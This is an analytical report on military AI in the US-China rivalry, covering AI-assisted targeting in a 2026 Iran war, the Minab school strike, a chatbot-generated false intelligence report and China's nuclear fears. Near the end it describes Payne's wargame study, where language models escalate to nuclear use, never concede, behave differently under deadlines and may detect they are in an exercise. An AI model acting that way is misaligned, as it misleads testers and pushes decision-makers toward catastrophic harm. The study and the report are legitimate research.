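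On the public evidence, the United States is ahead in military AI that is in use. It has a targeting system with more than 100,000 users that has been used in a war, and the PLA has no known equivalent. The American lead is less secure in the waters around Taiwan and the island chains near China's coast, where it would matter most. Jones and colleagues expect the PLA to bring very large forces to a fight there, while the United States would have to bring its forces across an ocean. A long war would also favour the side that can replace its drones. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said at a conference in September that the department was "really good" at the tactical uses of AI but not at linking its supply chains to prepare for a fight of 90, 120 or 180 days.

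## What have recent wars shown about AI in combat?

The United States and China have not fought each other since the Korean War ended in 1953, so the evidence about AI in combat comes from other wars. The closest case is the war the United States and Israel began against Iran in 2026, because American forces used the software they would probably use against China. But Iran is far less able than China to jam or destroy American systems. The war in Ukraine shows more about fighting under heavy jamming, though mostly on land and at short range.

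### Maven and Claude in Iran

O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that in the first 24 hours of the war, American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets with help from Maven and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The total reached 13,000 targets in little more than a month. Admiral Brad Cooper, who ran the American campaign as head of US Central Command (Centcom), said AI let his planners do in seconds what had taken hours or days.

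The US military normally plans strikes in six steps, which Shashank Joshi of The Economist has described and Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* summarises. A commander asks for options. Intelligence staff build a database of thousands of possible targets, along with a "no-strike" list of places such as schools. A "weaponeer" matches targets with munitions, and a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences of various strikes. Planners turn the database into a war plan, and operations staff use the plan to write orders for the attacking units. Maven shortens at least some of these steps, but Pentagon policy still requires a human to select every target.

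That requirement limits how much software can speed up the whole process. If human checks used to take a tenth of the time between a request and a strike, software that did everything else instantly would make the process only ten times as fast, unless people also spent less time on each check. Cooper's comparison of seconds with days can therefore be true of single tasks but not of the whole campaign.

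Accounts differ on what Claude did inside Maven. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. According to The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026), Centcom used Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles. Defense One describes Claude as an interface that helps Maven's other parts work together but does not recommend targets itself. Its main argument is that Maven could already combine data and assess bomb damage before large language models existed.

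Defense One's explanation of where most of the targets came from seems more likely, but it is an outsider's deduction, and Centcom declined to comment on specific systems. Anthropic may not know either, since one of its officials said the company had not validated Claude for compiling target lists and had no way of knowing how the military was using it, according to Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots*.

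### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a missile struck Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School, a girls' school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. Just Security, a website on law and security, identifies the weapon as a Tomahawk cruise missile, and experts know of no country in the war other than the United States that operates them. Several news organisations have reported that a preliminary military inquiry found that American forces were likely responsible. President Trump said in June that he did not think the United States was to blame.

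The building had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guards naval base. Iran fenced it off sometime between 2013 and 2016. It had its own entrances by early 2016, and Google Earth showed an outdoor play area by 2017, according to a Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The official American targeting database still listed the site as a naval facility.

That database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often depends on staff who update it by hand. The Government Accountability Office described its "long-standing deficiencies" in 2020, and its more automated replacement is years late. An intelligence analyst noticed that the site in Minab had changed and recorded this in another digital tool in 2019, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). The tool had no link to MIDB, so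 the remark never reached commanders. Analysts reviewed the building several more times over the following years, but nobody corrected the record. Targeting officials were working from seven-year-old images.

Later checks failed too. The Pentagon's platform for developing targets alerted users to re-verify old intelligence. Three sources told CNN that officials had ignored these alerts for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. A commander can also order "target vetting", an optional process in which officials review new images and any disagreement over what a target is. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be "unthinkable" to skip this before the opening day of a campaign. Centcom reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it used this process.

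In 2025, the Trump administration also ended a programme, launched by the Pentagon in 2022, that called for planners to map where civilians were before an attack. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) quotes current and former officials as saying that the programme's policies would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the following year. The officials were talking about American strikes in general, and nobody has shown that the programme would have caught this record.

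Counts of the dead in the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, range from just over 150 to 182. *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg account of the Pentagon investigation carried in The Straits Times, gives more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that a United Nations mission counted 157 dead and saw grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died.

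An American official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that it had hit the site of the school. Investigators submitted their findings to Centcom in April. Hegseth's advisers planned to withhold the report until at least after the midterm elections on 3 November, and the Pentagon had still not released it late that month.

### How much of the blame belongs to AI?

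A wrong record would have misled planners even without AI. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, and investigators blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel. In Minab, people failed to pass on the analyst's remark, correct the record or act on the alerts. Retired general David Petraeus believes a human also made the final decision to strike.

Software may still have contributed. According to Bloomberg, Pentagon investigators listed over-reliance on AI among the causes, along with flawed intelligence and outdated images. EconoTimes, also citing Bloomberg, says Maven had recommended the site. The report is still secret, so outsiders cannot tell what "over-reliance" refers to. An officer may have accepted Maven's recommendation without checking the evidence, or the staff may have trusted the system to catch old data that it was never built to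 catch.

Defense One infers from the strike that Maven helps produce targets faster than people can validate them. A hypothetical example shows why this would be dangerous. Suppose 2% of proposed targets are based on wrong records, and a staff that reviews 100 targets a day catches 90% of these errors. One mistaken strike then gets through every five days. If software raises the number of targets to 1,000 a day, the same staff has a tenth of the time for each. If they then catch only half of the errors, ten mistaken strikes get through every day, 50 times as many as before.

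The first day of the war is an imperfect example of this, because Washington chose the date and Centcom could check its target list beforehand, so haste at that stage was avoidable. The pressure to move quickly probably grew later. A former senior military official told Defense One that after about two weeks of any conflict, commanders have worked through their prepared list and start demanding new targets.

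There may also have been too few people to do the checking. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, says a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also says that targeting declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the posts.

AI could also have helped prevent the strike. A program that compared the targeting database with Google Maps might have flagged the building for a person to check, and the Pentagon introduced a similar effort in late June. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features and so do not get them.

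### Do people check the machine?

Requiring a human to select each target protects civilians only if that person examines the software's output. Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, makes this less likely. Several 2026 studies covered by Defense One found a similar problem with language models. Wharton researchers found that people who use these models spend less and less time scrutinising the results and rely on the AI's judgement even when they know it is wrong, a pattern the researchers call "cognitive surrender". A Princeton paper found that a popular chatbot's ordinary answers made people more confident but brought them "no closer to the truth".

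A paper from the Air Force Research Laboratory argues that language models push their users towards the same dominant styles of reasoning. Morteza Dehghani, who co-wrote it, adds that experienced analysts may then stop using the intuition that helps them spot rare exceptions. A school inside the old boundary of a naval base is one such exception.

None of this research tested officers choosing targets, who have training and legal duties that ordinary chatbot users lack. Those officers also work under time pressure and may not be able to see the original evidence, which could make them defer more to AI. The Minab record went uncorrected through several reviews, some of which probably took place before the military had language models. The studies make over-reliance on AI a plausible cause of the strike, but they don't show that it was one.

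In 2024, Bloomberg published Pentagon data showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30%. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites these figures in discussing the lessons of Minab. The software has probably improved since then, and the error in Minab was about what a building was used for, which image recognition alone might not have revealed. Still, if analysts deferred to a system with that record, they would make more mistakes than if they relied on their own judgement.

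Supporters of Maven claim that it makes strikes more precise. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, finds no evidence that it has reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The rise in deaths does not by itself show that AI caused it, because deaths can also rise when commanders strike more often or under looser rules. Allam reports that the administration had lowered the level of authority needed for lethal force and widened the categories of permitted targets.

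### MizarVision

The Iran war also produced evidence about Chinese AI. MizarVision, a company founded in Hangzhou in 2021, uses AI to search satellite images and the signals that ships and aircraft broadcast. It holds a certificate that the PLA requires of its suppliers, though it is not part of the PLA. As American forces gathered for the war, its images showed the movements of two aircraft carrier groups and the number and types of aircraft at bases in Israel, Saudi Arabia and Qatar, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces*. Its software also identified fuel depots and radar installations, IBTimes UK's *Chinese Firms Used AI Satellites to Show Iran Exactly Where US Troops* reports. The results were public, so Iran's Revolutionary Guards could see them.

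On 8 May the US government sanctioned MizarVision and two other Chinese companies. The State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says the sanctions were over satellite imagery that enables Iranian strikes on American forces. The accusations against the three companies differed. According to a government editorial from VOA, MizarVision published open-source images, The Earth Eye provided imagery to Iran, and Chang Guang collected imagery in support of Iranian requests. China in Space's *U.S. Sanctions Three Chinese Space Firms Over Alleged Iran Ties* calls the charges against MizarVision and Chang Guang vague. It suggests that the two companies' real offence was continuing to share images of the region after American firms had stopped at their government's request.

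Chang Guang's case is more closely tied to combat. In 2024 Iran's Revolutionary Guards bought a satellite that had belonged to Chang Guang's network, and later used it to watch American bases, including Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia. Chang Guang had also trained an AI model on 16 Nvidia chips to identify aircraft, warships and military sites in its images. But Business Today's *From Silicon Valley to orbit* reports that CNBC could not confirm that anyone had used the model on the images taken before and after the Iranian strikes of March. China's foreign ministry denies that Chinese commercial satellites had any link to the strikes.

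The companies may also be exaggerating. Someone in China's private defence industry who knows MizarVision's platform said it has no real-time access to American imaging sources. Another Hangzhou firm, Jing'an Technology, published what it said was a recording of communications between two American stealth bombers, then later deleted it. American officials doubt that Chinese firms can penetrate such communications. Analysts point out that the American operation to capture Venezuela's president in January surprised Beijing, although MizarVision says it tracked the build-up months in advance.

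MizarVision is in one respect better evidence about a US-China war than Maven's record in Iran, because it involves Chinese software looking for American forces. Air bases in Japan or Guam cannot move, and commercial images would be enough to count the aircraft parked there. Warships are harder to follow because they can stop broadcasting their position and a satellite photograph is soon out of date. The PLA also has military satellites, so China can see at least as much as MizarVision's posts show.

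### Ukraine

Most small attack drones in Ukraine need a pilot, who steers by radio while watching video from the drone's camera. Jammers near the target can cut the link in the last few hundred metres. Terminal guidance is meant to solve this. The pilot picks a target while the link still works, and software on the drone follows the target's image until impact. Such a drone is not an autonomous weapon in the sense used here, because a human selected the target.

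In a 2025 study for CSIS, Kateryna Bondar estimated that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. That would cut the number of drones used per hit from between five and ten to fewer than two. Her estimates come from a war in which both sides keep changing their equipment, so a jamming method or a decoy could lower the hit rate again. Even half of that improvement would greatly reduce the number of drones and trained pilots needed.

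Software does much worse when it has to find its own targets. A Ukrainian drone developer told Livingstone that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because the rest are camouflaged. This is consistent with Bondar's estimate, because following a tank that a pilot has already marked is far easier than finding one under a net. The developer's figure suggests that Ukraine would lose many hits if it removed the pilot altogether, and doing so would also pose a risk to civilians.

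These results apply only partly to a war over Taiwan. At its narrowest, the strait is about 130 kilometres across, too wide for most of Ukraine's small drones, so they would be more useful to Taiwanese troops attacking landing craft near a beach. Software may also recognise ships on open water more easily than vehicles hidden in trees. Jamming would probably be at least as heavy as in Ukraine, which makes terminal guidance attractive to both the American and Chinese armed forces.

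### Gaza

The Israeli army has acknowledged using the Gospel, a system that recommends sites to strike, and has said it helps produce targets quickly. The evidence on a second program, Lavender, is disputed. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The magazine said officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each name, although they knew the program was wrong in about 10% of cases. The army denied using AI to identify militants and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

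Gaza is a small, crowded territory that Israel had watched for years, so the war there is weak evidence about a war at sea between two great powers. It is more relevant to human review. If the officers' account is right, a human approved each name, but the 20 seconds they spent on it is too little time to discover that a record is wrong.

### Does AI change who wins?

The Iran war does not support the idea that the side with better AI might win battles it would otherwise lose. Cooper said in March that AI tools let American leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react". Axios reported that he told Washington in July that the list of targets was mostly exhausted. Yet in late November, nearly nine months after the war began, Iran was led by Khamenei's son and was still attacking American forces in the region and the few oil tankers that risked the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former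 State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory".

Feldstein is right about Iran, where the Pentagon could destroy the targets on its list and still not get what it wanted. American generals had the same trouble in Korea and Afghanistan, without AI. But Iran is weak evidence about a war with China. The United States already had overwhelming superiority over Iran, so AI mostly let it do sooner what it could have done anyway. In a fight over Taiwan, many of the targets would be ships and missile launchers that move, and the first days might decide whether Chinese troops got ashore, so finding a target an hour sooner could matter much more than it did in Iran.

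Ukraine's drones provide similar evidence, since terminal guidance can multiply the effect of each one. However, Russia has fielded similar drones, and an improvement does not decide a war when both sides have it. The United States and China would probably copy each other's improvements too, though perhaps too slowly to affect a short war.

Faster targeting also uses up weapons faster. Cooper was short of targets by July. China has far more targets, so in a war with China, American forces would probably run short of long-range missiles before they ran short of targets.

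## How could the rivalry start a war that neither side wants?

The United States and China could end up at war over a dispute that both governments meant to keep small. The war with Iran, by contrast, began because Washington decided to attack and picked the date. A dispute or conflict can escalate, meaning it grows wider or more violent, without anyone intending it.

AI could contribute to an unwanted war in four ways. Commanders may act on false information that looks authoritative, or have too little time to check it. China may fear losing its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Drones or robot ships may fire on each other. The most direct evidence concerns false information, which brought American forces close to boarding a Chinese ship in spring 2026.

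### A chatbot and a cargo manifest

During the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the case that September in a CNN article, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

The report came from an analyst at Special Operations Command. According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, the analyst entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined public information with intercepted communications from classified databases and misidentified the material on board. The analyst did not notice the error, used AI again to format the finding as an official intelligence report, and sent it out.

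Commanders treated it like any other report. A boarding team armed itself and military aircraft took off. Officials did not look more closely until shortly before the operation. They called off the boarding after learning that a chatbot had produced the main finding. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

The account depends on four anonymous sources, and neither the Pentagon nor the command's Pacific branch, which had supplied the original intelligence, answered CNN's questions. It is also unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. That may matter little, since Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* reports that a former senior official told CNN the internal tools are mostly copies of commercial ones "wearing lipstick". CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly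 Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that they also warned that the armed forces have no joint guidelines for catching AI mistakes when they choose targets.

A boarding would have caused a serious diplomatic incident, but a war would have needed several more bad decisions, so one source's claim that the report "almost started a war" is probably too strong. In a close precedent from before modern AI, US intelligence wrongly believed in 1993 that a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American warships shadowed it for weeks, until inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none. China demanded an apology and did not get one, and nobody fired a shot. But China had a weak navy then. It now has a base in Djibouti and could send warships to protect a merchant vessel.

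The Yinhe incident also shows that intelligence agencies can make this kind of mistake without a chatbot. AI made the 2026 mistake easier to spread because the analyst could quickly produce something in the format of an intelligence report, which officers take as a sign that trained people have weighed the evidence, even though nobody had. Automation bias may explain why the analyst believed the chatbot, but it cannot explain why the commanders trusted the report, because they apparently did not know that a chatbot was involved.

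Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, criticizes politicians for fixating on AI escaping human control while ignoring an operation that humans controlled throughout. The criticism is reasonable, although humans also stopped the operation. They did so at the last moment, and no routine check seems to have required them to review it.

### Why alarms about rare things are usually false

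Even a very accurate system gives mostly false alarms when it looks for something rare. Suppose one ship in 10,000 carries nuclear components, and screening software flags 99% of the ships that carry them but also wrongly flags 1% of those that don't. It would raise about 100 false alarms for every real one.

Among a million ships, 100 carry the components and the software flags 99 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900, which makes 9,999 innocent ships. Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are right, or about 1%. As a formula:

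P(real, given an alarm) = (0.99 × 0.0001) / (0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.0098

A second check of the same quality helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first's. If a ship fails both checks, the chance that the cargo is real rises to about 49%, and failing a third independent check raises it to about 99%. Restating the first check's result in another form adds no evidence. When the analyst had AI rewrite the chatbot's finding as a formal report, readers mistook it for a second judgement.

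In practice, analysts do not pick ships at random. If other intelligence had already put the chance at one in 20, a single alarm from this software would be right 84% of the time. Nobody has published the chatbot's error rate or what the analyst knew beforehand, so we do not know how likely the report was to be wrong. A commander should ask how plausible such a claim was before the software produced it. In a war over Iran's nuclear programme, a ship full of nuclear parts probably seemed more plausible than it should have.

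### Minutes instead of days

Time gives people a chance to catch such errors. When American analysts found Soviet missiles in Cuba in October 1962, many of President Kennedy's advisers at first favoured bombing them. Kennedy took six days to respond, and announced a naval blockade instead. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) argues that the superpowers avoided a direct war partly because their leaders had hours to decide, talked to each other and understood which acts might bring nuclear war.

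In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer monitoring it, had only minutes to judge whether the warning was real. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm, and later explained that a real American attack would not have begun with only five missiles. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for launches.

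AI could leave leaders less time to make decisions even if it stays out of nuclear weapons systems. Researchers at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, or SIPRI (2025), warn that it may do this by speeding up conventional operations, and that a recommendation from an opaque decision-support system can push a leader towards acting. An AI system might also interfere with a nuclear command network. American and Chinese security experts, whose joint dialogue helps inform official talks, think either government might then have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026).

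Marshall Billingslea, a former American arms-control envoy, told senators in December 2025 that China was moving towards "launch on warning", which means firing when sensors report incoming missiles, before any land. IANS's *US Senate sounds alarm on China’s nuclear surge, AI war risks* (2025) quotes him as calling the result a "hair trigger kind of environment". Billingslea is a critic of Beijing, and his claim is about where Chinese policy is heading. If he is right, a Chinese officer in Petrov's position would have much less room to doubt a warning.

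Others argue that fast software gives leaders more time to think. Suppose a missile takes 30 minutes to arrive and officers need 15 minutes to detect it, confirm the warning and brief the president, who then has 15 minutes left. If software cuts the officers' part to five minutes, the president has 25. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026), a survey for SIPRI, documents similar arguments by Chinese scholars. A 2018 report from Tsinghua University suggested that better reconnaissance can give credible information to governments that do not trust each other. In 2022 an academic at Dalian Maritime University wrote that AI could make early warning more reliable and help inspectors enforce arms-control agreements.

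Both arguments are sound, and which one applies depends on what people do with the minutes they save. In Iran, American commanders seem to have used the time to strike more targets. A leader who fears a nuclear attack has better reasons to use it to check whether the threat is real, but can safely wait only if the country's weapons would survive an attack. In 2020, when SIPRI presented an earlier report on AI and nuclear risk, Saalman said that AI was unlikely to be the trigger for nuclear use and that regional tensions and misread signals also mattered. China's worry about whether its missiles would survive an attack is one of those tensions.

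### China's fear for its missiles

China's nuclear strategy depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that China has about 620 warheads. The United States has about 3,700 in its military stockpile and deploys about 1,800 of them. China's smaller arsenal can still deter an attack, but only if enough of it would survive one. The last treaty capping US and Russian long-range nuclear arsenals expired in February 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*.

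Mobile launchers help China's missiles survive an attack. These large trucks spend most of their time in tunnels and garages. To destroy one, the United States would have to notice it leave, follow it and hit it before it fires or hides again. Satellites collect far more images than analysts can study, so image-recognition software could pick out vehicles shaped like launchers. Other software could compare these sightings with radio signals and the known habits of missile units, predict the truck's route and direct the next satellite to it. Maven already combines sources in this way for ordinary targets.

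The base-rate problem applies here too, though, because China has millions of heavy lorries. A detector that mistook 1% of them for launchers would raise tens of thousands of false alarms. Decoys would add more, and camouflage would hide some of the real launchers, as it hides targets in Ukraine. The search becomes practical only if several independent clues point to the same vehicle.

Chinese military researchers still take the threat seriously. Chris Buckley of The New York Times reviewed more than 100 recent Chinese studies, civilian and military, and published his findings on 23 November 2026. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the researchers behind these studies worry that AI could help American forces find, track and strike China's nuclear missiles faster. Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing wrote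 that AI and other technologies could cut the time for an American nuclear decision from the usual 15 to 30 minutes to 90 seconds or less.

The 90-second decision time is a scenario, as Clubic's *La dissuasion nucléaire chinoise face à l'IA américaine* stresses, and nobody has measured it. But its effect on a mobile launcher is easy to estimate. Suppose a satellite spots a truck that can drive at 50 kilometres an hour, and an American submarine's missile needs 15 minutes to arrive. If Washington takes 30 minutes to decide, the truck could be anywhere within 37.5 kilometres when the missile arrives, an area of about 4,400 square kilometres. If Washington decides in 90 seconds, the radius falls to under 14 kilometres and the area to about 600 square kilometres. Roads and mountains would reduce both areas. The faster decision makes the search area about seven times smaller, but it is still too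 big for one warhead. The attacker would also have to track the truck during the missile's flight and steer the warhead towards it.

Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, said China fears the United States could attack any Chinese weapon as soon as it leaves its hiding place or starts to move, according to UDN's *中國620枚核彈頭恐難保*. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua, thinks Beijing gives such risks great weight in its strategy. Two PLA institutes also warned this year that China's own AI could amplify false data throughout the chain of command.

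These studies are good evidence of Chinese fear but weaker evidence of what American AI can do. Buckley's review does not show that AI can already locate Chinese missiles, and it includes no official statement from Beijing, as La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (2026) notes. Saalman found that Chinese writing on the subject draws heavily on Western publications, especially American ones. A hundred Chinese papers may therefore repeat a much smaller number of American claims, some from people trying to sell their systems.

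Still, fear alone can change what China does. In a 2018 Tsinghua report included in Saalman's survey, Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng argued that AI could unsettle the balance by making a country's retaliation less credible, even without destroying its ability to retaliate. They expected leaders on both sides to feel more pressure to strike first. They suggested that defenders could attack the enemy's sensors, mislead its software or deceive it about where the missiles are, but recognised that these measures would deepen the security dilemma. A Chinese attack on American satellites would look to Washington like the start of a war, even if China meant only to hide its launchers.

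China has already responded to its sense of vulnerability, whatever part AI plays in it. It has built about 320 missile silos in its northern deserts, and in July it tested a long-range missile from a submarine. The Pentagon expects it to have around 1,000 warheads by 2030. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), some experts see the build-up as a response to American missile defences and precise conventional weapons, while others see a more ambitious policy. An American promise of restraint might slow the build-up, but only if the first view is right.

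### Finding a launcher and disarming a country

An attacker who wants to escape retaliation has to destroy nearly all of the other side's missiles at once. Suppose China had 100 mobile launchers on the road and the United States had a 95% chance of finding and destroying each one, independently of the others. On average five would survive, and the chance of destroying all 100 would be about 0.6% (0.95 to the power of 100). Even with a 99% chance for each launcher, at least one would probably survive, and a single missile can carry several warheads.

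Launchers are also only part of China's nuclear force. The United States knows where China's 320 silos are, but it would probably aim two warheads at each to allow for failures. That would take 640 warheads, more than a third of those it deploys. Finding Chinese submarines at sea would require a separate search with different sensors. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* lists what a disarming attack would require, including the detection of submarines and launchers, more precise guidance, and defences good enough to stop the missiles that survive. He thinks AI could make all this feasible, but only by making large space systems much cheaper and speeding up military research, and his forecast is about weapons that do not exist yet.

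Instead of searching for China's nuclear weapons, an attacker might use a cyberattack to block the order to fire them. Chinese analysts have observed that AI could help an adversary find weaknesses in the systems that support nuclear forces, according to the Jamestown Foundation. Such an attack would be very risky, because testing it beforehand would reveal it, and a single working radio link might be enough for China to retaliate.

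An American president would therefore be reckless to count on disarming China. But Chinese leaders cannot inspect American software, so in a crisis over Taiwan they might move their launchers out of the tunnels as a precaution. American sensors would detect the movement, and systems like Maven would report it within minutes. Even without finding the launchers the United States would need to destroy, AI would have made the crisis worse, because each government could mistake the other's precautions for preparations to attack.

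### When uncrewed craft meet

No well-documented case exists of American and Chinese uncrewed craft fighting each other, so the evidence comes from incidents in which only one side's craft was uncrewed. In December 2016 a Chinese navy ship seized an American underwater drone near the Philippines and returned it five days later. In 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Trump approved air strikes in response but called them off, saying that killing 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

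In 2001 a Chinese fighter hit an American spy plane near Hainan island. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 Americans on board for 11 days. Uncrewed craft can make a clash less dangerous because there is no pilot to avenge or captured crew to bargain for. In war games run by the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg, military personnel retaliated less severely for a lost drone than for a lost crewed aircraft.

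But drones could also lead to more clashes, because losing one is less serious than losing a crewed aircraft. Commanders may send drones where they would not risk a pilot, and the other side may be more willing to shoot at them. If each incident is half as likely to escalate but there are five times as many incidents, the total risk is about two and a half times as high. Nobody has good estimates of how much drones would change either the number of incidents around Taiwan or the chance that one escalates.

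Autonomous weapons could also escalate a clash faster than people can intervene. Suppose both sides program their drones to return fire with 20% more force than they received. After ten replies, the fire would be about six times as strong as the first shot, and machines could get that far before an officer understood what had happened. If each reply were 20% weaker instead, the fire would shrink to about a tenth of its original strength. The outcome depends on rules in each side's software that the other side does not know. A less dangerous version of this happened in May 2010, when automated trading helped cause American share prices to plunge and recover within minutes. Stock exchanges can halt trading in such cases, but no outside authority could make two fleets stop firing.

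Drones still have limited range, fuel and ammunition, and commanders can restrict where autonomous weapons may fire, so a skirmish between small drones would probably end before it became a war. The greater danger is that an uncrewed weapon hits something valuable. In June 2025, Ukraine used small drones to attack Russian bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. A Russian article cited by SIPRI (2026) suggested that Moscow might respond with a nuclear strike. Russia did not, which is somewhat reassuring, but it was already at war and had thousands of other warheads. China, which has fewer warheads and worries more about losing them, might react differently if American drones attacked a missile base during a conventional war over Taiwan.

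### Language models in a nuclear crisis

Armies already use large language models, so researchers have begun to test the advice these models might give in a crisis. For *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

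In every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models saw them described in words, without a ranking. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more violent one to represent an accident, and only that model knew what had happened. Nine games had no stated deadline, and the other 12 had one.

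At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic attack, meaning an attack on the enemy's homeland. The table shows the share of games in which each model reached each level, and the share it won.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
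| Threatened a strategic nuclear attack | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |
| Won, without a deadline | 100% | 25% | 0% |
| Won, with a deadline | 33% | 38% | 75% |

The models reached all-out war three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, each time because an accident escalated a choice that was already extreme. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Nuclear threats seldom worked, since opponents stepped back after only 25% of nuclear moves.

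GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most. Without a deadline, it was so restrained that its opponents learned to ignore it, and it lost every game. With a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game and won three-quarters of them. A developer who tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended games would have judged it cautious. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the deadline's effect from the scenario's, because each deadline came with its own scenario.

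Payne cites two older experiments with similar results. In a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, several models tended to escalate simple conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and by Payne's account the models were significantly more aggressive.

There are good reasons not to read these results as a forecast. Payne calls his scenarios "deliberately artificial". His rules gave every game a winner, including those that ended in nuclear strikes, whereas real leaders expect to lose any nuclear war. Some scenarios also included a warning that an opportunity might not come again, and the models then repeated this as their reason to attack. Training may enable a model to detect that it is in an exercise, and the training data include a great deal of Cold War strategy that treats nuclear weapons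 as usable. Payne ran only 21 games, and developers have since released stronger models that may play differently.

As Payne says, nobody proposes letting a language model decide on nuclear war, and the United States and China agreed in 2024 that humans should keep that decision. The more realistic danger is the advice a model might give a tired officer who needs options before a deadline. If that advice never includes a concession, the officer may not think of one. Payne's experiment does not show that officers would follow such advice, but it makes the question worth testing with real military staffs.

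### Do arms races cause wars?

Political scientists have argued for almost half a century about whether arms races lead to war. Much of the argument started with Michael Wallace's 1979 paper, from which Scharre takes his definition of an arms race. Wallace examined 99 serious disputes between great powers. Of the 28 that followed an arms race, 23 (82%) ended in war, compared with 3 (4%) of the other 71.

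Wallace's figures are weaker than they look because he counted each pair of countries in the two world wars as a separate case, so those two wars produced much of the pattern. In 1983 Paul Diehl grouped such cases together and measured build-ups differently. He found that only a quarter of the disputes that followed a mutual build-up ended in war, and that about three quarters of the wars had begun without such a build-up. Susan Sample later found that build-ups made disputes between major powers more likely to end in war before 1945, but found little sign of this afterwards. Nuclear weapons are the most likely explanation.

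Even in the older data, it is hard to tell whether arms races cause wars, because governments that expect a war also buy weapons. The naval race between Britain and Germany had largely ended by 1912, with Britain still ahead, and the First World War began two years later over a crisis in the Balkans. Russia's army build-up probably did contribute to the war. Russia planned to finish a large expansion by 1917, and German generals argued that if war was coming, it should come before then.

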